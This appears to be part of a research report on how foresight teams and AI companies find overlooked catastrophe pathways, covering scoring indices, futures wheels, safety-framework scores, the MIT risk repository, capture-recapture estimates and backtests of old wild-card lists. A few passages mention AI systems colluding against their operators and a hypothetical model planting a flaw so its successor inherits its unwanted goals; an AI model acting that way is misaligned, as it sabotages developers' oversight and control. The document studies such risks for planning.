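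The hospital planners could adapt these questions with few changes, but they would need to think about whom to ask. In the Finnish survey, 48% of respondents were academics and 11% came from the private sector. A panel of AI researchers could tell the planners how often different models make the same mistakes, but probably not how many days' supply of antibiotics a ward keeps.

### The Arlington Impact Index

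Petersen's index rates the impact of an event and has no factor for probability. Experts score the event on seven factors, which Hauptman and Steinmüller list. The table applies these factors to the misread recall, the slow handover of decisions to AI, and a deliberately silly event in which every phone in the world switches to the same ringtone tomorrow. The scores are illustrative and run from 1 to 5. On every factor, a higher score means a greater total impact.

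| Factor | What earns a high score | Misread recall | Slow handover | Ringtone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The event could happen soon | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Reach | The effects are global and not local | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability | Those affected would find it hard to adapt | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Certainty of outcome | The outcome is very uncertain | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Opposition | People strongly oppose the outcome | 5 | 2 | 3 |
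| Rate of change | The change takes days and not decades | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Power | The change strikes close to a person's essential being | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | | 29 | 24 | 21 |

The ringtone would hurt nobody, yet it scores within three points of the slow handover. When a team adds up the scores, high scores for speed and reach can make up for a very low score for harm.

The recall scores higher than the slow handover mainly because of rate of change and opposition. It is debatable whether these factors should favour the recall, since a slow change that few people oppose may be harder to stop. Without them, the slow handover would lead by 21 to 19. The timing score has a different fault, because it measures how urgent an event is, which is a poor guide to how bad it would be.

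The numbers also rank the levels on a scale without measuring how far apart they are. On the scale for rate of change, a change that takes months is about thirty times slower than one that takes days, while a change that takes decades is ten times slower than one that takes years. A team that assigns one point to each step treats these differences as equal.

It is safer to keep the seven scores side by side and to check whether a ranking survives different weights. The organisers of the 2009 exercise did something like this. They calculated the value of each issue as a weighted sum:

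V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the issue's scores for relevance to EU policy, novelty and probability, and the w's are the weights. The organisers specified only the order of the weights, with relevance highest and probability lowest, then used software to compare collections of issues under all the weights that fitted this order. A collection was ruled out if another scored higher under all of these weights, and an issue was "core" if it belonged to every remaining collection.

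They then ran the analysis twice more with the same ratings. To find disagreement, they replaced the average scores with the variances and put novelty first. To find rare events, they gave the most weight to improbability, calculated as 8 minus the average probability on the seven-point scale. A major war by 2020 was a core issue only in the analysis of rare events.

### Tracing the consequences

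Scores indicate how bad an event might be but not how the harm would come about, so many teams also use a Futures Wheel. The group writes the event in the middle of a sheet, writes its direct consequences around it, and then asks what would follow from each one.

The direct consequences are that hospital pharmacies lock up safe antibiotics and doctors prescribe a substitute. Soon the substitute runs out. The manufacturer's agent also uses the shared model and has misread the recall. The cancelled orders fit that misreading, so the agent cuts production. Surgeons postpone operations, and some patients with serious infections die. Months later, staff who no longer trust recall notices ignore one about a drug that really is contaminated.

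The most useful discovery here is the manufacturer's mistake. A supplier would normally question a sudden collapse in orders, so the planners had been relying on an outside check that no longer exists.

A shortage of antibiotics would be a grave emergency, but probably not a global catastrophe. It would come closer to one if agents running on the same model also managed food distribution, freight and payments, and one misreading spread through all of them before anyone could step in. The planners would need a wider group of experts to judge whether that could happen.

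Wheels grow quickly. If each event has six consequences, three rounds produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 entries. Bengston and two colleagues got more than two hundred entries from a wheel about abrupt climate change, and some of the later ones were wild cards themselves. In the European Commission's guide to the method, the exercise usually stops at the third round to avoid tiring the participants. Another reason to stop is that each added link makes a consequence less likely. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, a consequence three links away has a chance of only about 34%. Because a wheel branches outwards, it also has no natural place for loops, such as the one in which the cancelled orders confirm the error that caused them.

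The FESTOS security project shows how a team can work from a list of technologies towards a story. The team first scanned for technologies at an "embryonic" stage and noted how people might use or abuse them. For a selection of these, experts estimated when each technology would arrive, how easily terrorists or criminals could abuse it, how likely it was to become a real threat in different periods, how severe the threat would be and which parts of society it would affect most. The team used these estimates to rank the technologies by "abuse potential" and "threat intensity". It treated low likelihood combined with high severity as a possible sign of a wild card.

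Experts in technology, security and foresight then met for a workshop, where they paid special attention to combinations of technologies. They put together the internet of things, programmable matter and molecular manufacturing, and imagined everyday objects that could repair themselves. This led to the hostile signal mentioned earlier, which turns self-repair into self-destruction. During a breakout session, one participant remarked that such objects might end up on the black market. After the workshop, the team used this remark to change the setting to a flea market, where people sell old things that the signal can't harm. A writer supplied the characters and the plot.

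The experts rated the technologies before the workshop participants looked at combinations. This order is risky because a technology can be harmless alone but dangerous together with two others, and a team that discards low-rated technologies before the workshop will miss those combinations.

Writing the scenario as a story exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a diagram, because the writer has to decide how people earn their living and what they are afraid of. In a story about the recall, somebody has to be the first to notice. The planners try a night pharmacist, then realise that she sees only her own hospital's orders and would assume that the recall was genuine. Nobody in the region compares orders across hospitals. But a writer can bring in prejudices through an adjective or a metaphor, and a vivid scene may seem more likely than it is. Hauptman and Steinmüller recommend a review by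 a small editorial team or by experts who took part earlier in the process, and warn that too many contradictory comments can ruin a scenario.

### Naming the signals to watch

The last step turns the scenario into a short list of observable signals, which are hard to choose well. A good signal is much more likely to appear if the event is approaching than if it isn't. For a RACE2050 wild card about energy becoming abundant, the experts' suggestions included a drop in oil prices, "environmental critical events" and "Tesla car". Oil prices fall for many reasons, and "Tesla car" doesn't specify what to observe.

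The other difficulty is the number of signals. Bengston notes that there were hints of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but analysts would have had to pick them out from thousands of irrelevant signals and connect them in time. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, propose using a team's existing scenarios to help identify the important weak signals. This makes the search manageable, though a team that looks only for signs of its own scenarios will be slow to notice anything else.

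From the recall scenario, the hospital planners could derive three signals:

1. **The share of medicine orders that pass through agents on one model.** Vendors could report this every quarter. A rising share doesn't make an error more likely, but it increases the number of hospitals that would make it together.
2. **Shared mistakes in a test.** The planners give agents from two hospitals the same 200 confusing notices. If each agent misreads 10% of them and the errors are independent, both should misread the same notice about twice. Fifteen shared mistakes would be a warning. Some notices would confuse any model, so the planners should also test two agents that use different models.
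3. **The time staff take to notice a mistake in a drill.** If a planted dummy order used to last an hour and now goes unnoticed for two days, a real error would have much longer to spread.

Each signal needs a threshold and a planned response, or the planners will watch the numbers rise and do nothing. They might agree, for example, that once a single model handles half of the region's orders, the next contract must go to a vendor that uses a different model. Someone also has to keep measuring the signals. Bengston criticises the RACE2050 method for taking a lot of busy experts' time and for being a one-time effort. A pharmacist could repeat the hospitals' three checks every few months, but the planners would still need to review their list of assumptions whenever the vendors changed models or the agents took on new work.

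## Which AI failure pathways do current risk lists leave out, and how can the gap be measured?

The hospital planners could do every step of their exercise well and still not know how many dangers they had missed. AI companies and researchers have the same problem. Comparing their published risk lists shows which dangers get little attention. Estimating how many dangers appear on no list is harder, but ecologists and software engineers have a method for a similar problem.

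### What AI companies have promised to look for

After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the scoring for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

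One criterion concerns unknown risks. To score well, a company must commit to searching, before it releases a model, for dangers it hasn't already listed. The search can cover new kinds of risk or new routes to a known kind. The company must also explain why the searchers have enough time, access and expertise. A search by its own staff counts for 70% of the score and a search by outsiders for 30%.

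A company gets 0% for not mentioning the subject and 10% for barely acknowledging it. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Amazon scored 10%. NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 scored 7% because each got 10% for an internal search and 0% for an external one.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, and a company may search harder than it promises. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for. SaferAI gave the company no credit for this because its framework didn't commit to the practice. The criterion also excludes searches after release, which SaferAI scores separately. On that score, Meta got 63%, G42 and Cohere got 25%, and no other company got more than 10%. Anthropic has since replaced the framework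 that SaferAI scored.

Still, a company can make such a commitment, because OpenAI once did. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and conceded that the existing categories were almost certainly not exhaustive. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework no longer includes this commitment.

Most of the frameworks cover between two and four kinds of risk, usually drawn from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the five pathways in the earlier toy list, the designed pathogen and loss of control fit easily into these categories, but the shared fault and the slow handover of decisions don't.

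Some companies' rules for choosing risks make such omissions likely. OpenAI and Meta consider, among other things, whether a risk is measurable and whether its harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow and poorly understood danger is unlikely to qualify. Cohere leaves out AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously because it considers studies of the likelihood of harm methodologically immature. This is a reasonable way to avoid speculation, but it can also exclude a risk because few people have studied it.

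In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a related bias in many company frameworks, which concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do. The frameworks are less systematic about how people deploy the model and what tools and access they give it. They could easily miss the misread drug recall, because it requires no dangerous capability, only a common model and the authority to cancel orders.

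Records of past incidents are also limited because they cannot include events that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attract publicity. Published taxonomies can reduce blind spots, but they may also seem more complete than they are.

The two groups of researchers differ over why unknown risks get so little attention. Stelling and colleagues say the research literature contains methods for open-ended search, but companies have generally not committed to using them. Ziosi and colleagues think existing techniques are poorly suited to unknown risks and complex interactions, and list the problem as unsolved. Both could be right, because a company could start searching now with existing methods and still not know how much it would miss.

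The European Union comes closer to requiring a search. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four risks, much the same as the usual four in company frameworks. They must also follow a structured process to identify others. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on information about the model and about incidents. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk, decide which are systemic, and develop scenarios for the risks they have identified.

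This duty is broader than the promises in most frameworks, and the Code counts a model's tools and access among the sources of risk. But the company makes its own list of risks, and the Code has no test of whether that list is complete. A signatory could consider each of the five broad headings, find no new risks, and have no way of knowing whether it had missed any.

### How much the published lists cover

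*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest comparison of published lists. It collects risks from existing taxonomies and frameworks and sorts them by type of harm. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in 24 subdomains. The average document covered 8 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it |
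|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

The average of 8 subdomains makes the field look more careless than it is, because some documents were not meant to be comprehensive. A report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, for example, covers only the subdomain it is about. The figures can also overstate a document's coverage, since a passing mention counts as much as a full analysis. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

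The percentages are also a poor guide to which catastrophes are missing. Few documents cover unequal performance across groups, for example, but this injustice seldom leads to catastrophe. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, are a better candidate for a neglected danger. A group of systems can be dangerous even if each is safe alone. In one example from the repository, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for emergency vehicles shared the goal of clearing the road, yet blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

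The repository cannot show that a danger is missing from every list, because Slattery and colleagues built its 24 subdomains from the risks in the documents. Every subdomain therefore appears in at least one document, and a low percentage means that most of the documents omit it.

### Pathways that arrived late

Three pathways that gained names and detailed treatments only in 2024 or 2025 give some idea of what the earlier lists had underplayed.

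In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms that interact. Manipulation weakens trust in public information, insecure systems make infrastructure easier to attack, and economic disruption leaves governments less able to respond. None of these is an existential catastrophe, but together they wear down a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Earlier discussions of existential risk had mostly imagined a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

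A safety framework that covers one model at a time is badly suited to this pathway. Ziosi and colleagues warn about companies that judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If each of twenty successive releases raises the overall risk by 3%, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total rises by about 80% (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces their work. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, organisations that use it will tend to outcompete those that don't. Institutions will then have less reason to satisfy people, who will also have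 fewer ways to influence them. These losses reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and culture. Eventually people may be unable to recover their influence.

This argument doesn't depend on any AI system disobeying anyone. The main dispute is whether people would notice in time and use their remaining power, including votes, property and their own AI advisers, to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would be enough, because each step towards greater reliance on AI would benefit whoever took it.

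Multi-agent risk, the third risk to appear late, is in five of the repository's documents, all published in 2024 or 2025. Hammond and colleagues divided it into systems with the same goal failing to coordinate, systems with different goals coming into conflict, and systems colluding against their operators' wishes.

"Late" needs some qualification in all three cases. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a gradual loss of human influence in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, and economists had studied interacting algorithms for years. The later papers named each danger and worked out a mechanism for it, which made it easier for others to examine the danger and add it to their lists.

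All three came from research papers rather than wild card exercises, but their reasoning resembles the step of stating an assumption and negating it. Many people had assumed that humans would stay in charge if no AI system tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues asked what would happen if that were false. A 2018 exercise that did the same might have reached the idea sooner, or its participants might have considered the assumption too obvious to write down.

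### Estimating the gap from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, an ecologist can catch some, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software and the number of articles on a topic.

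For two lists the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of entries that appear on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose two teams list AI failure pathways without seeing each other's work. The first lists 40, the second lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30 pathways, or 40%. If it found the same share of all pathways, the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so an estimated 42 are missing from both lists.

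Even if every assumption holds, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 130, which would leave 7 to 72 pathways undiscovered.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, lists the method's four classic assumptions: the population does not change between the two samples, every member is equally likely to be caught, the samples are independent, and entries are matched across lists without error. All four are hard to meet for AI failure pathways.

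The most obvious difficulty is that the two searches may not be independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence to mean that one searcher's finding an item has no effect on the chance that the other finds it. Two teams of AI safety researchers who have read the same papers will often think of the same pathways. Their lists will then overlap more than those of independent teams would, and the formula will underestimate how many pathways remain to be found.

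The table keeps the lists at 40 and 30 and supposes that the true total is always 100.

| Entries on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 136 | 36 |
| 12 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 24 | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

As the overlap grows, the estimated gap shrinks even though the real gap widens. In the last row, the second team's list only repeats part of the first team's, so the formula gives a gap of zero, although 60 pathways are still missing.

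The same error can occur when the teams have nothing in common except that some pathways are easier to think of than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 pathways are easy and 50 are hard. The first team finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 35 + 5 = 40. The second finds 50% and 10%, which makes 25 + 5 = 30. If chance alone determines which pathways each team finds within each group, the expected overlap is

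50 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 18

The estimated total is then about 67. The teams have found 52 pathways, so the formula implies that about 15 are missing. In fact 48 are missing, and about 40 of those are hard ones. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for neglected catastrophes, because the pathways the estimate leaves out are mostly the ones they want to find.

### A check against the repository

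The MIT repository allows a rough check of the formula, using subdomains instead of pathways. Its taxonomy has 24 subdomains, a known total to compare with an estimate from two documents. That estimate depends heavily on which two documents are used.

One of the 74 documents is a taxonomy of language-model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. It covers 13 subdomains, the same 13 as a 2021 report by the same lead author. Both documents omit the other 11 of the 24 subdomains, but the formula gives 13 × 13 / 13 = 13, which implies that they omit none.

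*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a better paper to pair with the 2022 taxonomy. It covers 6 subdomains, 3 of which the taxonomy also covers, so the estimate becomes 13 × 6 / 3 = 26. That is close to 24, partly by luck.

With a third partner the formula breaks down. A 2023 survey of AI alignment by Jiaming Ji and colleagues covers 3 subdomains, none of them in the 2022 taxonomy, and dividing by zero gives no answer. Statisticians often avoid this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

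(13 + 1) × (3 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 55

This is more than twice the true figure. The formula gives a higher estimate of what remains undiscovered when there is less overlap, but these two documents lack overlap because they cover different subjects.

The same 2022 taxonomy gives estimates of 13, 26 and 55, depending on which list it is paired with. Someone could therefore make the field's work look nearly finished or barely begun by choosing the second list to suit.

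Agreement among assessments of AI risk management should be discounted similarly, because the assessments share contributors. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both the framework scores and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Peter Slattery and Stephen Casper worked on both *Open Problems* and the repository. The three works examine different evidence, but they aren't three independent findings of the same gap.

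### Matching, changing and adding lists

The other two assumptions also cause problems. Matching entries is difficult because, as Slattery and colleagues observe, writers use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens. Suppose the two teams share 12 pathways, but the person comparing the lists recognises only 8 of the matches. Missing the other four raises the estimate from 100 pathways to 150. The earlier test of whether one safeguard would stop both pathways could serve as a matching rule, as long as the teams agree on it before comparing their lists.

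The set of pathways also changes over time, because companies keep giving AI systems new abilities and new jobs, and each can create a new route to harm. If the second team works a year after the first, some of its entries will be pathways that didn't exist when the first team met. The two teams should therefore work at about the same time, and their estimate will apply only to that period.

With three or more lists, an analyst can check whether two of them share unusually many pathways, which can help detect teams that think alike. But each extra list doubles the number of possible patterns of presence and absence, so ten lists produce 1,024 patterns, far too many to study with a hundred pathways.

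Adding more lists does not remove the basic difficulty either. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) describes the general procedure of fitting a model to the people who appear on at least one list, then projecting it onto those who appear on none. The quality of the estimate depends on how well the model fits the unlisted people. Applying this procedure to AI failure pathways means assuming that the pathways nobody has thought of resemble the ones somebody has, which is doubtful.

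Software engineers have the most relevant experience with the method. When several people inspect the same code or design document, an estimate of the remaining defects helps a manager decide whether to order another inspection. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared such estimates with the actual number of defects left. In their own comparison, no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimates could be substantial. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) found in simulations that an estimate from two inspectors could still lead to better decisions than a policy of never inspecting again.

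That lower standard is probably right for wild card exercises, because an organiser can decide whether to hold another workshop without knowing whether 42 or 60 pathways are missing. But software engineers can correct their methods over time as users run into many of the defects that inspectors missed. Correcting estimates of missing AI catastrophe pathways in the same way would require catastrophes to happen.

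The method also requires a small change to the procedure described earlier, in which organisers merge duplicates as they go. They would also need to keep each participant's original list, which takes almost no extra work. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the counts that capture-recapture needs, which are the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. These counts are lost if only the merged list is kept.

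### Counting empty cells

Another way to look for gaps is to draw a grid of causes against harms and see which cells are empty. Hazard analysts, who look for ways industrial systems can fail, have long wanted this sort of check. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of a chemical plant, Taylor argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate.

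Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. These three questions form a grid of causes, and the table gives the share of risks in each of its eight cells. The table omits about half of the risks because at least one of the three answers was mixed or unclear.

| Who causes the harm, and how | Before deployment | After deployment |
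|---|---|---|
| Person, intentionally | 2% | 18% |
| Person, unintentionally | 3% | 4% |
| AI system, intentionally | under 2% | 5% |
| AI system, unintentionally | 2% | 14% |

The emptiest cell is for AI systems that intentionally cause harm before deployment. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users have it, so this cell includes systems that work only inside the company that built them. For example, a model that helps write its successor's training code might plant a flaw that gives the successor its own unwanted goals. A team planning a wild card exercise could usefully spend an hour on this cell.

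Someone would still need to find out why the cell is nearly empty. Researchers may have neglected the danger, or they may discuss it without specifying when it happens, which would put their entries in the half that the table leaves out. In other grids, some cells will be empty because they describe things that can't happen.

A full cell can be just as misleading. The misread drug recall belongs with unintentional harm by AI systems after deployment, which already contains 14% of the risks, so anyone using the grid to find gaps would look elsewhere. Gradual disempowerment would have been hard to spot for the same reason. The repository's subdomain for loss of human agency includes people delegating key decisions to AI, and a third of the documents mention the subdomain. But its description is mostly about individuals who feel powerless or lose mental skills. The cell would have looked full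 even if every document had left out the idea that whole institutions might stop needing people.

A deeper limitation of grids is that an analyst can fill every cell and still miss risks that the chosen rows and columns don't cover. Slattery and colleagues began with the six areas of risk in the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. Many risks didn't fit, most often those concerning the safety of AI systems themselves, attacks on them, and failures of competition or governance. The team had to add a seventh domain, which now includes loss of control, so a grid built on the original six areas could have left that risk out.

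The first version of the repository, in August 2024, had 777 risks in 23 subdomains. The number of risks has since more than doubled, but the team has added only one subdomain, for multi-agent risks. This may be because few broad kinds of risk remain to be found. It may also be because coders, who must put each risk in the most suitable existing category, tend to find a place for it even if its mechanism is new.

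A clear advantage of grids is that people can reuse them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies that include AI risks. Such work can show whether lawmakers and researchers overlook the same risks.

It makes sense to apply the capture-recapture formula within each cell of the grid, because the grid shows where to look and the formula estimates how many scenarios are there. Suppose a team of engineers and a team of pharmacists each list ten ways that people could deliberately misuse the hospitals' purchasing agents, and eight entries appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12.5, and the teams have found 12. They then list ten accidents each and share only two. The estimated total is 50, and they have found 18. The estimate of 50 is probably too high, because engineers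 and pharmacists tend to think of different accidents. It is also imprecise, since one more match would lower it to 33. Even so, the planners would do better to spend their next session on accidents.

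## What did past wild card exercises foresee, and what did they miss?

A backtest compares an old list of dangers with what later happened, whereas capture-recapture and grids compare lists with other lists. AI risk lists are too recent for much backtesting, so most of the evidence comes from wild card exercises on broader subjects, which are now twelve to twenty-five years old.

### A fall in travel, with the wrong cause

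In January and February 2014, experts rated the 14 wild cards in RACE2050, the EU transport study. Nine of the cards were about new technology, including flying cars, delivery drones and roads that recharge electric vehicles as they drive. Two were geopolitical: a complete end to economic relations between the United States and the EU, and mass migration into Europe. The other three were slow travel, the abandonment of networked systems after repeated cyberattacks, and a drastic fall in passenger travel.

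Passenger travel did fall drastically six years later. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted 4.5 billion air passengers in 2019 and 1.8 billion in 2020, a drop of 60%. Air passenger numbers in the EU fell by 73%, according to Eurostat, and rail travel there fell by nearly half.

But in the RACE2050 scenario, travel fell because technology let people work, study, shop and see a doctor online, so they hardly needed to travel. In 2020, people stopped travelling because of a virus and government restrictions, and many took up video calls because they couldn't travel.

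None of the 14 cards was about a pandemic. Disease appears once in the results, where an expert suggested "major spread of illness" as an early sign of mass migration. At least one respondent had therefore thought of an epidemic, but as a cause of migration.

The experts also got the timing wrong, expecting a fall in travel to reach a medium likelihood only by about 2035. The signs they proposed watching included cheap, fast internet connections, falling car sales and more online shopping, none of which would have given any warning in December 2019. The actual fall was temporary, and world air traffic had passed its 2019 level by 2024. An airline that used the card to plan for a slow loss of business travellers would have prepared for the wrong problem, though the card might still have led someone to ask how long the company could survive without passengers.

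The migration card has a similar record. The experts rated it unlikely, with its likelihood rising only slightly over time, but more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe the following year. The card's scenario also included a collapse of border controls, but several countries instead brought back checks they had abolished.

The team conceded that its experts' imagination had limited the list. When it compared the cards with an analysis of the transport industry's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, it found that none matched the opportunities that involved restructured markets. The experts had not mentioned any economic wild cards, and the team concluded that they were probably overlooking sudden changes in markets.

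This comparison was a good idea, but it could not have exposed the missing pandemic. The team had built its analysis of the industry from figures on trade, exports, GDP and energy use, so the comparison could reveal a gap in economics but not in public health. A grid has the same weakness if its rows and columns leave out the danger.

Most of the respondents came from the United States, Europe and Israel. The team argued that having no one from China or Japan did no harm, because it wasn't looking for information that only experts there could provide. In hindsight, East Asian transport planners who had worked through the 2003 SARS outbreak might have suggested a card about disease.

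### A thousand items and no pandemic in print

The iKNOW project was much larger, with more than a thousand items. Ravetz and colleagues print five wild cards for each of 21 "Grand Challenges" and 11 research themes, which makes 160 entries, or about 120 without repeats.

None of the wild cards is a natural pandemic in humans. The two health lists include the end of ageing, the end of animal experiments, a "Doc-in-a-box" that lets people diagnose and treat themselves, and an official "Traditional European Medicine" based on the herbal knowledge of monasteries. The technological risk list includes swarms of remote-controlled insects that infect people or crops, synthetic organisms that eat the plastic in cities, and a disease that wipes out the algae the world depends on for fuel.

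The printed health lists don't include a pandemic, although in the text beside them Ravetz and colleagues mention SARS, describe EU research on the spread of influenza and say that epidemiologists are anxious about future flu pandemics. Perhaps the team thought pandemics were too familiar to be wild. That would be a reasonable ground for leaving them out, but the team didn't apply it consistently, since the printed cards include a severe accident at a nuclear power station and a repeat of the 1970s oil crisis. The database may also have contained a pandemic that nobody selected for print. Either way, an official looking for surprises to prepare for would not have found on the health page the pandemic that came nine years later.

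The printed cards give algae much more attention than pandemics. Five of them depend on a boom in algae fuel: the algae disease, a shortage of phosphorus for farming, terrorist attacks on algae plants, the replacement of oil, and Australia's rise to become the world's biggest energy producer. All five were among the ten cards the project assigned to Finland. The boom has not happened, so half of the Finnish list has so far failed because of one wrong assumption. Myllylä and colleagues also noticed at the time that Finland probably couldn't grow algae efficiently anyway.

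AI appears in the printed lists mostly as a companion or a servant. In one card, people come to prefer robots to human partners, and in another, personalised avatars do as their owners ask. No card describes an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Under three headings, the project printed a weak signal about robots with human social skills, warning that giving machines such skills could take "decades of person-years in manual programming". Within about a decade, developers were giving models conversational skills by training them on large amounts of text, with very little of that programming.

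Two cards on the list for information and communication technologies came closer. "iBrain vs. Brain Point" describes software that turns thoughts read directly from a person's brain into a coherent draft. Chatbots have been writing coherent drafts for the general public since 2022, but from typed instructions. The other card, an "information crisis", describes smart media that select what information each user receives, and so isolate people in a world of incomplete or false information. This card explains how the crisis would happen, and many people would say it has come true. The idea was already familiar, since Eli Pariser had published *The Filter Bubble* a few months before.

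The ratings have not held up much better than the lists. The cards that Finnish experts considered most important included the closure of universities whose research did not meet industry's needs, and machines in supermarkets and petrol stations that diagnose diseases. The 51 people who answered the wild card questions also thought decision makers were poorly prepared for several cards of at least moderate importance. The four that Myllylä and colleagues name are a very cheap water filter, fuel made from rubbish, the collapse of fisheries, and the disappearance of the national electricity grid because households make their own power. The gap between importance and preparedness was narrower in these answers than in Hauptman and Steinmüller's account of the whole project.

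The Finnish experts also gave the water filter a high likelihood in both the short and the long term, so by their own ratings it wasn't a wild card. An exercise that keeps such entries will get more hits, but the extra hits will be events that people already expected.

Hauptman and Steinmüller judged iKNOW's use of science fiction favourably on the basis of the ideas themselves. A separate backtest would be needed to show whether events suggested by novelists have come true more or less often than those suggested by researchers.

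### Older catalogues did better on disease

John Petersen's catalogue is older and shorter, and it does include a pandemic. KurzweilAI's 2001 adaptation of his book has an entry called "Global Epidemic", in which disease kills a major part of the world's population. COVID-19 was much less deadly. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population. Petersen also claimed that no great plague had ever spread across the whole planet, but the 1918 influenza did, killing tens of millions.

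Petersen's chain of events from an epidemic to the collapse of the airlines was more accurate. Most airlines survived 2020, many with government aid, but the quarantines and the sharp fall in air travel did happen. The RACE2050 team cited Petersen's book when it wrote up its results, yet its cards left out a connection between disease and travel that had been in print for 13 years. The team's problem was therefore partly how it chose among known ideas, and more imaginative experts would not necessarily have solved that.

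Steinmüller and Steinmüller's 2004 book also included disease. Its table of contents lists 58 wild cards (Hauptman and Steinmüller put the number at 55), including "The new plague" and "Bacteria become immune". The economic entries include "World financial crash", four years before the 2008 crisis, and "Euro collapse". The AI entry is "Your friend, the robot", which sounds closer to iKNOW's artificial companions than to a catastrophe.

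Petersen returned to the subject after the financial crisis in Petersen (2009), *How “Wild Cards” May Reshape Our Future*. He lists old scenarios that "no longer appear so wild", including a stock-market crash and terrorism that overwhelms governments' defences, but doesn't say how many of his others had failed to happen. He then offers five new ones: a worldwide spiritual awakening, rapid cooling that starts a small ice age within a few years, usable energy from the vacuum of space, the first cloned human, and the Obama administration's release of proof that aliens have visited Earth. None of the five has happened. The five did not include a pandemic, and the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic in June 2009, soon after the article appeared in the March–April issue of *The Futurist*.

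| Wild cards | Human pandemic | Financial crisis | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen's book, as adapted by KurzweilAI (2001) | "Global Epidemic" | Stock-market crash, by Petersen's later account | One sentence on machines that resemble sentient beings |
| Steinmüller and Steinmüller (2004) | "The new plague" | "World financial crash" | "Your friend, the robot" |
| Petersen's new cards (2009) | None | None | None |
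| iKNOW's printed cards (2011) | None | Dollar hyperinflation, a run on the banks, a carbon-market bubble | Companions, avatars |
| RACE2050 (2014) | None | None | A ban on human drivers |

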